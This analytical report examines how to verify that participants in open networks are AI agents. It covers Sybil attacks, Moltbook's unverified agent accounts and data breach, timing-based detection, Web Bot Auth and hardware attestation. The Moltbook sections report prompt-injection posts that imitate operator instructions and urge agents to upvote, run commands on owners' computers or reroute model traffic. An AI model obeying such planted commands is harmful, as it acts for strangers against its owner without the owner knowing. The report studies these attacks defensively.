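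Douceur asked whether participants could prevent this without a central authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different entity. They could set every identity a task that uses computing power, storage or bandwidth, and accept only those that complete it. But the task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can complete it under ⌊ρ⌋ names at once (ρ rounded down), so an attacker with 50 times the resources can pass as 50 participants. If the tests do not all run at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and create an unlimited number of names.

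Asking established members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with enough accepted names can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread among participants and how closely those participants coordinate.

Douceur's entities can be anything that takes part in the network, such as a person at a computer, a script or an AI agent. His problem is also separate from verifying type. If the translation firm runs a hundred bidding agents under a hundred names, every one would pass a perfect test for being an agent, but the firm would still be carrying out a Sybil attack. The typist would fail that test, but he has only one account, so he misleads nobody about the number of participants.

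### Guaranteed, irrelevant or overlooked

Type receives little attention in this work for two reasons. In closed frameworks such as MetaGPT, the operator creates the members and so guarantees their type. In research on reputation, electronic institutions and Sybil attacks, type is irrelevant by design, because the systems depend on how participants behave, what they may do, or how many there are.

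Neither reason fits the recent catalogues well. OWASP's advice on controlled hosting does rely on a guarantee, but Huang's marketplace has a public registry that attackers can manipulate, so nobody can assume that every listing is genuine. The catalogues also give no argument that type is irrelevant. They define the participants as AI agents and then list what could go wrong. OWASP leaves general security threats to its other guides, but that doesn't explain the gap, because posing as an AI agent is a threat only in systems that have AI agents. The question of type is best described as overlooked, even if the oversight has been harmless for most of the systems that the catalogues cover.

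Researchers may have overlooked the question partly because of how they select literature. Raza and colleagues searched mainly for work published between January 2022 and May 2025 and excluded papers that dealt only with traditional, rule-based agents, which left them with 180 studies. These criteria are sensible for a survey of language-model agents, but they exclude most of the people who had thought about systems open to unknown participants of every kind.

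Xu and colleagues' claim that security models omit entity type is therefore well supported. Some existing entries, such as the one for stolen tokens, cover ways a non-agent can get in, but none lists being a non-agent as the problem.

Their explanation for the omission is less convincing. People and rule-following programs shared open systems for years, and electronic institutions invited both. Language-model agents were missing, so the exact mixture of three types is new, but sharing a network was not enough to make type a security question. The fish auction sold to people and programs on the same terms, so neither had a reason to pose as the other. Websites began to use CAPTCHAs when they had to protect things meant for people, such as free email accounts and votes in online polls. Type becomes a security question when a service reserves something for one type of participant or draws conclusions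 from a participant's type. Services that do this for AI agents are recent, which explains the timing better than the new mixture does.

The claim to have identified the problem first needs the most qualification. CAPTCHAs already verified entity type in the broad sense, though they looked for humans. Xu and colleagues also describe five open-source projects, including MoltCaptcha and ClawCha, whose developers had independently recognised the need to verify AI agents and built tests to do it. Xu and colleagues argue that a short script could pass those tests, but the developers had still seen the problem. The March 2026 paper is therefore new in defining the problem formally and in separating agents from scripts as well as from people.

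## Moltbook, an agents-only network that could not check its members

Moltbook is a discussion site, laid out like Reddit, where only AI agents are allowed to post, comment and vote. People may only read. Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026, and it became famous within days because its members appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. The site had no way to find out who was behind the accounts, so it could not establish whether agents had really done any of this.

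### How an agent joined

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described the admission procedure on 30 January, when the home page counted 32,912 agents. The page offered one button marked "I'm a Human" and another marked "I'm an Agent". Most members ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Joining took four steps:

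1. The owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's website.
2. The agent ran the commands in the file to register an account. It received an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to show which account it is using.
3. The agent passed a claim link to its owner.
4. The owner posted a message on Twitter (now X) to confirm ownership.

The file also contained the commands for reading and writing posts. Its last part used OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a list of tasks that the software works through each time it wakes. If at least four hours had passed since the agent last visited Moltbook, it was to download another file from the site and follow those instructions too.

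This procedure checked only the human. The message on Twitter showed that somebody was willing to claim the account, but none of the four steps required a language model. The commands were ordinary web requests, printed in full, so a person could type them or put them in a script. After these steps, the server accepted any properly formed request with a valid key. Moltbook had given up the control a closed system has over who creates its members, and it did not add a check that those members were AI agents.

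In an article published on 3 February, Wired journalist Reece Rogers showed that a human could post on Moltbook. Rogers copied the commands meant for agents and used them to post directly.

### The exposed database

The security company Wiz found a worse problem while browsing the site as an ordinary visitor would. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser included a key to its database. Such a key is harmless if the database limits which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so the key gave access to everything in it, including about 1.5 million agents' API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Schlicht had said publicly that he had AI build the site and wrote none of the code himself.

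The key also allowed writing, which Wiz proved by changing the text of a live post. Wiz kept reporting security holes to Moltbook's team through the night of 31 January, until the team closed the last one at about 01:00 UTC.

While the database was open, anyone could take any agent's API key and post under its name or rewrite its existing posts. Even if an account belonged to a genuine agent, readers could not be sure who had written a particular post.

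The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is evidence of possible Sybil attacks, but it doesn't show whether AI agents ran the accounts. An owner with 88 accounts might have had 88 agents, 88 scripts, or one agent and 87 unused accounts. Registration had no rate limit, so a short loop could create millions of accounts.

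Most of the 1.5 million registered accounts were probably idle. *When Agents Talk* (Cheong, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company 10a Labs of malicious activity on the site, collected 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. About 39,500 accounts, less than 3% of the total, had written them. The registration figure is therefore weak evidence of what the active members were.

### Five thousand posts in a minute

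At 16:06 UTC on 31 January, 4,999 posts appeared on Moltbook within one minute, mostly or entirely from an account called Hackerclaw. They repeated a slogan that ended "AI Agents United – No more humans". An agent posting once every four hours would take more than two years to publish that many.

Cheong and colleagues traced two campaigns that day to Hackerclaw and a second account, thehackerman, and thought that one operator probably ran both. The slogan campaign came to 5,295 posts, starting with a single trial post at 04:24, almost twelve hours before the main flood. The other campaign produced 1,884 posts, 1,018 of them in one minute. It targeted agents by imitating the hidden instructions that a language model receives from its operator, with fake commands to upvote and follow. An agent might obey these commands, which a human reader would probably ignore.

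No person can type 83 posts a second, and repeating a slogan doesn't take a language model, so the sender was almost certainly a script started by a person. Its posts were meant to steer the genuine agents on a site that was supposed to admit only agents.

### Moltbook after February

In early February, Moltbook began requiring accounts to solve a puzzle before posting. A language model can read the puzzle quickly, but a script can forward it to a model. Cheong and colleagues note that people could also get past it by hand. On 10 March, Meta said it had agreed to buy the site and would bring the team into its Superintelligence Labs division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

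Under the new rules, it was still uncertain whether all the members were agents. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied the site from 19 April to 3 May and found 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors. The busiest tenth of them wrote 78% of the posts, and one account posted every 3.4 minutes on average for fifteen days. Cha and Kim took such volumes as evidence of automation but said they could not verify that all the accounts were non-human, so they limited their claims about "agents" to claims about the text.

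By 6 June, Moltbook's home page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified". If that label means an owner has claimed the agent, as it seems to, owners had claimed about 7% of the accounts. A claim helps identify who is responsible for a post, but it doesn't show that an AI agent runs the account. Moltbook is still open and still authenticates agents through a message their owner posts on social media.

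### Reading human involvement from the clock

Outsiders had no better access to the accounts than the site did, but they could see when each account posted. Cheong and colleagues mention Ning Li's estimate that people may have influenced a majority of the active accounts. Li's paper, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), bases this estimate on the heartbeat, the schedule on which an agent wakes. An agent acting on that schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times, so uneven intervals should indicate human involvement.

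Li measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

CoV = σ / μ.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes fast and slow posters comparable. Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts. The mean is 4 hours. The squared deviations are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours and the CoV is 0.71 / 4 = 0.18. Another account leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 12 and 3.8 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 4.86 hours and the CoV is 1.21. The second account looks like one whose owner prompted an agent three times in a row, went to bed, and resumed the next day.

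Li classes accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. The data cover fourteen days and include 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. Li measured timing from posts alone, because agents can reply to a mention at any moment, and excluded accounts with fewer than five posts. That left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of the total, of which 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

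Leaving out comments also kept a second flood, this one of comments, from distorting the results. Four accounts had written 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the four accounts to one person with a script.

### Even gaps without an agent, uneven gaps without a person

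If the timed script from the job board posts a stored sentence every four hours, its CoV is close to 0 and it counts as autonomous under this test, although it has no language model. Li argues that regular timing is hard to fake because keeping it up takes sustained effort. That is true for a person posting by hand, but a computer's built-in scheduler can do it automatically. Li concedes elsewhere that a sophisticated operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

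Autonomous agents are also likely to be misclassified. The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, but the agent decides whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with the same independent probability p each time. The gaps between its posts then have a CoV of √(1 − p). If it posts on nine wake-ups out of ten, it scores 0.32. If it posts on half of them, it scores 0.71 and falls into the mixed class, even though no human intervened. Any agent that posts on fewer than three wake-ups in four would fall outside the autonomous class for this reason alone.

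Skipped turns can't push the score above 1.0, but longer interruptions can, such as a weekend with the owner's laptop closed, an outage at the model's provider, or a change to the schedule by the owner. A script that posts in bursts also scores high. Li found 118 posts with the "Karma for Karma" slogan from the January flood, all from accounts in the most irregular class. "Human-influenced" fairly describes a flood that a person launched, but it also covers an owner chatting with an agent.

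Li compared the timing classes with what the accounts posted and who owned them. If humans were prompting the irregular accounts, those accounts might be expected, for example, to post more advertising or to belong more often to throwaway Twitter profiles. Li reports a Cramér's V of 0.04 for both comparisons, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Li thinks the signals capture separate aspects of behaviour. That may be right, but then neither signal supports the claim that irregular timing indicates human prompting. Li therefore rests the main case on the unplanned shutdown that followed the security breach.

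### What the shutdown can show

Moltbook went offline after the breach and reset every API key. Li says the interruption lasted 44 hours and treats it as a natural experiment. Among the accounts that came back early, 87.7% were human-influenced, compared with a baseline of 36.9%. Li takes this to confirm that the timing classes distinguish accounts run by people from autonomous ones.

But after the reset, no agent could return until its owner set up access again, even if it had been posting for days without human help. This included accounts that posted at regular intervals afterwards. An early return is therefore a sign of an attentive owner. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, so the result is some evidence for Li's reading, though weaker than if agents had been able to return by themselves.

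The restart comparison uses a baseline of 36.9%, although Li classes 54.8% of authors as human-influenced. The lower figure matches an earlier round of the analysis, which covered the first ten days and included authors with as few as three posts. In that round, 2,877 of 7,807 authors (36.9%) scored above 1.0. The later round, which produced the headline figure of 54.8%, added four days and raised the minimum to five posts. If the baseline were 54.8%, the excess among early returners would shrink from 51 percentage points to 33, though that comparison would mix the two rounds.

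The revision also lowered the autonomous share from 26.5% to 15.3%. Li found that this share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% depending on which days were included, partly because a longer record is more likely to include an irregular stretch. Because the score depends so heavily on the observation period, it is hard to treat as a fact about the account.

The shutdown may even have caused some of the irregularity. An agent that posts exactly every four hours except while the site is down could have nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap would be 8 hours, the standard deviation 12 hours, and the CoV 1.5, so the agent would be labeled "human-influenced" even though it kept to its schedule whenever the site was up. Bringing the CoV back below 1.0 would take 77 regular gaps, which together with the 44-hour gap would last longer than the fourteen days that Li studied.

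Every account that posted both before and after the shutdown has such a gap, while accounts that joined later or never came back do not. Returning accounts would tend to look irregular regardless of what was running them, unless Li scored them only on their earlier posts. Li describes a filter for gaps under one second but no correction for the shutdown.

The dates are uncertain as well. Li dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours, not the stated 44. An end on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, and Li records some comments on that day. The start looks wrong too, because Cheong and colleagues logged 511 posts from the two spam campaigns between 17:48 and 20:53 on 31 January. Li says that the study went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

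### Who started the crazes

Li claims that people were responsible for the stories that made Moltbook famous. For each of six phenomena, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and looked up its author's timing class.

| Phenomenon | Timing of the first author found |
|---|---|
| Talk of consciousness | Irregular (above 1.0) |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Very irregular (above 2.0) |
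| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular (above 2.0) |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) |
| "My human" as a name for one's owner | Too few posts to classify |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |

None of the six crazes began with an author classed as autonomous, which Li presents as independent support for the method. But only four of the authors could be classified. If 15.3% of authors are autonomous, the chance that four picked at random include none is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. With the earlier round's 26.5%, it is still 29%. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if timing had nothing to do with who starts a craze.

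The first author to use a keyword may not have started the craze either. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. That post may not have influenced the ones that later went viral.

Li counts four human-seeded phenomena in the summary, probably the three with irregular authors plus the anti-human posts. The anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the breach to 0.14% after the restart, and Li infers that they had depended on people to keep them going. But they could also have declined because the topic went out of fashion. Use of "my human" fell almost as steeply, from 17.2% to 7.0%, and Li explains that case differently, by pointing to Moltbook's instruction file, which had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

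Li may still be right about the crazes. The Verge, for example, reported links between several prominent accounts and people with something to promote. Finding an account's owner and the owner's motive takes longer than computing a CoV, but gives much better evidence about a particular post.

### Steering an agent in advance

A person can decide what an agent posts without being present. Cheong and colleagues describe three text files that owners use to configure their agents: SOUL.md for beliefs and personality, HEARTBEAT.md for routines, and MEMORY.md for what carries over between sessions. An owner can write "you believe that this coin will change the world" into the first file and leave the agent alone for a month. The agent will promote the coin on schedule, and the timing test will class it as autonomous.

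The model chooses the wording, threads and timing of its posts, all of which may surprise the owner. Cheong and colleagues call this delegated agency and compare such agents to directed personas. The owner's control varies a great deal, since an agent's file may prescribe every topic or contain little more than a name.

Agents received directions from the site and other members as well as from their owners. The site recommended subjects to everyone through its instruction file, and some members tried to take control of other agents through their posts. Cheong and colleagues classed 3,378 posts as malicious, including some that urged agents to run commands on their owners' computers or to send their model traffic through a stranger's server. They did not measure how many agents complied. An agent that complied would have been following a stranger's instructions without its owner knowing and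 with no change in its posting schedule.

### A model without autonomy, and autonomy without a model

On Moltbook, the participation and autonomy readings of "is it an agent?" could give opposite answers about the same post.

| Source of the post | Did a model produce it? | Did a person direct it? | Likely CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, posting by hand | No | Yes | High, if there are enough posts |
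| A script on a four-hour timer | No | No | Near 0 |
| An agent whose owner prompts each post | Yes | Yes | High |
| An agent on its heartbeat, with a coin to promote | Yes | No | Low to middling |

The likely CoV matches the column about direction only loosely, for the reasons above. It doesn't help with the column about models, because the timer and the heartbeat can have the same CoV, as can Rogers and the owner who prompts by hand. Li's method is best understood as a rough test of autonomy among accounts already known to be agents, but Moltbook's accounts were not known to be agents.

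A reliable test for a language model would have kept out Rogers and the five thousand slogans, which would be very useful to anyone running such a site. But it would not have shown whether agents had founded a religion of their own accord, which is what the public wanted to know. If an owner told an agent to announce the Church of Molt, the announcement would pass the test because a model wrote it.

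## What signatures, registries and hardware attestation prove

Moltbook's readers could judge an account only by its posts and their timing, because an API key shows only which account sent a request. An operator could offer better evidence by signing each request with a key that outsiders can look up, asking a registry to vouch for the key, or running the participant on hardware that reports which program it has loaded. Websites already use signatures and registries to recognise crawlers and shopping assistants. Hardware reports are less common, but they come closer to showing what a participant is.

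### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets automated clients sign their web requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 because the usual ways of recognising a bot had become unreliable. Any client can copy the line of text that names a bot, and cloud companies share internet addresses among customers and reassign them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since taken over the protocol. The current text is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

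Suppose the translation firm wants the job board to recognise its bidding agent:

1. The firm creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on its own website, translation-firm.example.
2. The agent prepares a request and chooses which parts of it to sign. These must include the board's domain name or the full address of the page.
3. The agent adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and the label "web-bot-auth", and signs everything with the private key.
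4. It sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of signed parts and the address of the firm's website.
5. The board fetches the firm's key file, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against the key with the matching fingerprint.

If the check succeeds, the board can log, limit or block requests under the firm's address. The address is the identifier, so the firm can replace its key without losing its reputation. The board has to store each key together with the address that published it. Otherwise, a stranger whose key the board already knew could sign a request and name the firm's address in the header, and the board would attribute the request to the firm.

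If the signature covers only the board's domain, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the board until it expires. It covers the text of a bid only if the agent also signs a digest of that text. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a client has used a signature before.

In August 2026, Meunier and Major wrote that a valid signature proves that a holder of the key sent the request. Their September version warns that somebody could replay a signed message, so it states only that a holder of the key signed the parts the signature covers. If the signature expires quickly and covers the whole request, the board can be fairly confident that a holder of the firm's key sent this bid.

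If a thief copies the key, the firm can only remove it from the published file. Websites keep accepting the key until they refresh their saved copies of the file, which may take a day.

### The same signature from a script and a person

The translation firm could put the signing code in a small program that signs every request passing through it. The timed script could then send its stored bids through this program, and the typist could write his bids by hand and set his browser to send them the same way. Both sets of requests would carry valid signatures from the same key and name the same address, so the board's check would give the same result for the script, the typist and the bidding agent.

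The protocol allows all of this because it uses "agent" in an older sense. Meunier and Major define an agent as "an orchestrated user agent", and their examples are the browser Chromium and cURL, a command-line program for sending web requests, neither of which needs a language model. The user who starts the requests may be a human or another system. They also state that a valid signature isn't evidence of who operates the client, whether the client is harmless, or whether it has permission to do what it asks. The IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the working group, describes a similarly limited aim of letting a client show that it belongs to a particular company, developer or product.

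The board can't draw conclusions from a missing signature either. Most requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that the lack of a signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide.

Listing a public key on a website doesn't prove that the website's owner controls the key. IETF (2025) minutes record Jonathan Hoyland's objection that anyone can publish anyone else's public key at their own address. The translation firm could copy a famous assistant's public key into its own file and appear to own that assistant, although it couldn't sign anything with the key. The protocol addresses this by having a website sign its key file with every key listed in it. Singh (2026) reports in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* that none of the verifiers he had observed required these signatures.

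### Platforms that sign for their customers

Many agents use a browser that runs on another company's servers. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category for such agents called "signed agents". According to Lee's *The age of agents*, an end user generally directs a signed agent, the platform that supplies the browser signs its requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

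A customer of a remote-browser company can connect a language model to the browser or give it a fixed list of clicks. The company signs the requests in both cases and may not know which kind of program is in control. Cloudflare's own remote browser, Browser Rendering, is in the signed-agent category too. It also runs Cloudflare's URL Scanner, although the scanner has a separate signature.

ChatGPT agent is a stronger case because OpenAI supplies both the browser and the model. If OpenAI uses the signing key for nothing else, the signature is good evidence that a model is taking part, but weaker evidence that it is acting on its own. ChatGPT agent lets users take over the browser, for instance to type a password. If the browser keeps signing requests while they do, the website can't tell that a person has taken over.

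A platform's signature can also hide who is responsible. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs browser traffic with a single key for the whole service, so one abusive customer could lead a website to block all of them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Rijo also explains that Cloudflare addressed this problem in November 2026 with a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent.

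Singh proposes a registry that publishes keys for many small operators while each operator keeps its own private key. An operator could then change hosting companies without losing its identity. Singh's draft, which has no official standing at the IETF, requires the registry to describe how it checks its members. The draft's examples, in order of increasing assurance, are proof that the operator holds the key, proof that it also controls a domain, and proof of its legal identity. A human typist could pass even the last check by registering under his own name. A registry could add a level for clients it had confirmed to be AI agents, but it would first need a way to confirm that.

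### Other credentials and declarations

The same question applies to the other mechanisms a job board might use. OAuth lets an account holder give a program limited access without sharing a password. In mutual TLS, the client and server both present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. A decentralised identifier can come with a verifiable credential, which is an issuer's signed statement about the identifier's holder.

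Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) uses Agent Cards, files in which publishers describe what their agents can do. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds payment information to Web Bot Auth so that merchants can recognise registered shopping agents and connect them to customers. Google has also added a category for agents to reCAPTCHA, its bot-detection service. The table draws partly on a March 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues.

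| Mechanism | What goes in | What it proves | Who vouches for type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | A token issued after a grant of access | The client has a token with certain permissions | Nobody |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate and a proof made with its private key | The client holds the key named in the certificate | Nobody, unless the issuer checks type |
| Decentralised identifier with a verifiable credential | A proof made with the holder's key and an issuer's signed statement | The client holds the key, and the issuer made the statement | The issuer, if the statement mentions type |
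| A2A Agent Card | A description of skills on the publisher's website | That domain published the description | The publisher |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed request with customer and payment details | A registered agent's key signed the request | Visa, as far as registration checks type |
| reCAPTCHA's agent category | A signature or a declared name, plus observed behaviour | The client presented itself as an agent; the risk score is an estimate | The client or its operator |

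Xu and colleagues explain that Google assigns reCAPTCHA's agent category based on what clients declare. Google then scores the behaviour of these clients to estimate their intent, for example to tell a personal shopping assistant from a fleet of programs buying up tickets. Although this category looks most like an answer to the board's question, the timed script would enter it if it sent the expected signals.

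Agent Cards have a similar weakness. Since version 0.3 of A2A, publishers have been able to sign their cards, which lets a reader detect changes to the text. The signature doesn't show that the text is true, so the operator of the timed script can sign a card that advertises excellent reasoning.

Verifiable credentials can provide more evidence about their holders than Xu and colleagues allow, because a credential can include a statement about its holder. Xu and colleagues correctly argue that proving which key signed a credential does not show what its holder is. But if an inspector examined the bidding agent and signed a credential stating "this client uses a language model to choose its bids", the board would have evidence of the client's type. The strength of that evidence would depend on how thorough the inspection was and whether the operator could change the client afterwards.

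### IETF work after the November 2026 meeting

Web Bot Auth was still a draft when the IETF met in San Francisco in November 2026. The working group had adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September, about ten months after the group formed, and companies were already using the protocol by then. Meunier and Major intend the draft to become a standard, but it expires on 5 March 2027 unless they update it.

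Some participants had doubted that the group needed a new protocol. At the November 2025 meeting, several asked for a clearer account of the problem, and Brian Campbell suggested that mutual TLS would require fewer resources. Meunier and Major chose to sign the request instead of authenticating the connection because many websites sit behind proxies, where a TLS connection may end. A signature inside the request can pass through the proxy to the website.

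The OAuth working group is reconsidering its assumptions. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September and October on how permission should work when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals were at different stages, and the group hasn't necessarily accepted the ones it discussed.

In San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, which works on identities for programs running across several systems. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that one topic was the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If a bidding agent starts a second agent to translate a sample, the board may need to know which copy sent a message and what authority it has. According to the IETF minutes from July, WIMSE's draft on credentials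 for such programs was in last call, the final round of comments within the group, and its editors hoped to finish before the San Francisco meeting.

People at the meeting also discussed whether to start a group, called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do when they act for others. The IETF agenda for that session listed use cases, scope and a possible charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions.

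With better answers to these questions, the board would know which software is making a request and on whose authority, but that software could still be a script. The answers could also reveal a good deal about people. Flanagan worries that shared identifiers would let services connect one person's activities across different sites, such as job hunting and managing a medical condition.

### Vouching under penalty

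Xu and colleagues object that all these mechanisms verify who a client is, or what it intends, but not what it is. However, knowing who someone is can help establish other facts about them. For example, the translation firm could sign a contract stating that every bid under its key comes from an AI agent, and agree to pay a penalty if this is false. The penalty would give others reason to trust the claim even if they couldn't test it.

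Suppose the firm would gain g by passing off a script as an agent, the board would discover the lie with probability p, and the penalty is D. A firm that cares only about money would lie if

g > pD.

If a script saves the firm $500 in model fees and the board detects one lie in twenty, the penalty has to be at least $10,000 to remove the incentive to lie. A smaller penalty might keep a firm with a valuable reputation honest, while an anonymous operator could ignore a larger one and open a new account.

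The penalty for false statements can greatly increase the share of agents among the board's members, even if the board tests no clients. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 applicants are agents. Assume that the operators of all 100 vouch for them. If one in twenty of the other applicants comes with a false statement, only about 17% of the board's members are agents. If the penalty cuts false statements to one in a thousand, the share rises to about 91%.

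However, the penalty deters lying only if somebody can detect it. A customer soon notices if an operator doesn't deliver a translation but may never notice if a person did the work instead of an AI agent. To enforce the contract, the board would need other evidence, such as the firm's bills from a model provider, its internal logs or reports from former employees. Even large bills wouldn't prove that the model wrote the translations if the firm also used it for other work.

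The party that vouches for a participant must also know whether it is an AI agent. OpenAI knows whether its product calls its model, but a company that rents out browsers may know only that a customer's software clicked a button. Becker's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a post for Cloudflare, argues for making both users and agents' operators accountable. Rijo reports that Cloudflare is forming a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take this work to standards bodies, though it has not named the members. Greater accountability would make operators' statements more credible, including any about whether a participant is an AI agent.

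In their later paper, Xu and Li note that a script can use an authenticated agent identity, but they include verified declarations as one of several kinds of evidence that a website could combine into a score. This seems right, because an operator's word can be strong evidence even though the operator may be lying or mistaken.

### How hardware attestation works

With hardware attestation, the board can check which program is running without relying on the firm's word. The firm runs its agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the computer's own administrator can't read or alter through software. Intel and AMD both make server processors with this feature. Details vary, but the process is roughly as follows:

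1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for it.
2. The firm publishes the agent's source code and loads the finished program into the protected environment.
3. The hardware measures the program by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if the firm altered any part of the program.
4. The program creates its own pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the protected environment.
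5. The board sends a new random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the program's public key.
6. The board checks the signature on the report against the manufacturer's certificate.
7. The board, or an auditor it trusts, builds the program from the published source code and computes the hash. If it equals the measurement in the report, the published code is what the hardware loaded.
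8. The board accepts bids only if the program's key has signed them.

If m is the measurement, n the random number and pk the program's public key, the report is

R = Sign(m, n, H(pk)),

where H is the hash function and the signature comes from the hardware's key. Each part prevents a different trick. If m were missing, any program could produce the report. Without n, the firm could reuse an old report after replacing the program. Without pk, it could run the real agent on one machine to obtain a report and let the typist send bids from another.

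The firm has much less control over the signing key in an attested system than under Web Bot Auth, where it holds the key and can lend it to a script or a person. An attested system's private key exists only inside the program, so the firm can't hand it over unless the program contains a way to release it.

Attestation hardware can measure a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Nvidia sells graphics processors that can run a model in a protected environment. OWASP's guide nonetheless describes attestation as unavailable for language models. Measuring the weights identifies the model but doesn't show how it will behave, which is what someone worried about rogue agents would most like to know.

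### What the measured program must contain

The timed script can also run in a trusted execution environment. Its attestation report would be valid, and anyone who read the attested code would see that the client is a script. The typist could use a program that displays each listing and signs whatever he types. A valid report therefore identifies the code, but the board still has to work out what that code does.

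In a closed deployment, the operator connects the program to the model. Attestation lets strangers on an open network inspect that connection. They can then have the same guarantee as in the closed system, under the same conditions on who writes messages and holds credentials, but only if the measured code uses a model to choose the actions and gives people no way to command it.

Both requirements are easy to miss. Suppose the bidding agent's code sends each listing to a model at an address given in a settings file, and the hardware doesn't measure that file. The firm could enter the address of its own server, where the typist would read the listings and write every bid while the published code ran exactly as promised. To prevent this, the code could contain the model provider's address and check the provider's certificate, but the board would then have to trust the provider. Running the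 model inside the protected environment removes the need for that trust but requires more expensive hardware.

The code also has to use the model's output. A program might ask a model to assess a listing, discard the reply and send a stored bid. Someone who saw only the call to the model would mistake this script for an agent.

Human commands can enter through a remote login, an update mechanism or a file of instructions that the owner can edit. A careful developer can remove the login, include the instructions in the measurement and make every update change that measurement. However, an agent has to read something from outside to be useful. If the bidding agent reads job listings, its operator can post a listing containing the instruction "offer half the usual price". The developer can have the agent give the operator's text no more weight than a stranger's, but can't guarantee that the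 model will ignore it.

Even then, the instructions inside the measured program came from a person. If the Moltbook agent whose owner told it to promote a coin ran under full attestation, readers would learn that nobody was typing its posts. They could also read the owner's instruction, which Moltbook's users couldn't see.

### Exclusive control of an account

Attesting a program doesn't prove that it wrote a particular post on a social network if its developer also knows the account's password. In October 2024, Nous Research, a company that trains open language models, and a team from Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, tried to solve this problem. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024) describes their experiment.

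The developers of an agent called tee_hee_he gave it a Twitter account, an email account and an Ethereum wallet, and ran it in a trusted execution environment. The program generated the wallet's private key inside the environment, along with new passwords to replace the ones the developers had used to set up the accounts. An attestation report let outsiders check which code held these secrets. The developers also programmed it to release the passwords after a set time, so that they wouldn't lose the accounts for good.

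The email account mattered because anyone who can read a user's email can usually reset the user's other passwords. Open login sessions and connected apps can also give a former owner a way back in, so a program that takes over an account has to end those sessions and disconnect those apps. The program can't shut out the companies that run the services. Twitter could still suspend the account or restore a person's access, and the hardware would not record it.

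The experiment showed that developers can give up control of an agent's account for a limited time and offer evidence that they have done so. That is much better evidence of autonomy than the regular posting times Li looked for on Moltbook. The agent still wasn't independent of people in every sense, because its developers had written the code that prompted it and other users could try to influence it through their replies.

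### Verifying the model's output

If a model runs on a provider's servers, attestation of the agent's program doesn't cover the model. Verifiable inference would let a customer check that a particular model produced a given output. One approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes, but producing it took just under 15 minutes, which is a long wait for one step in a conversation.

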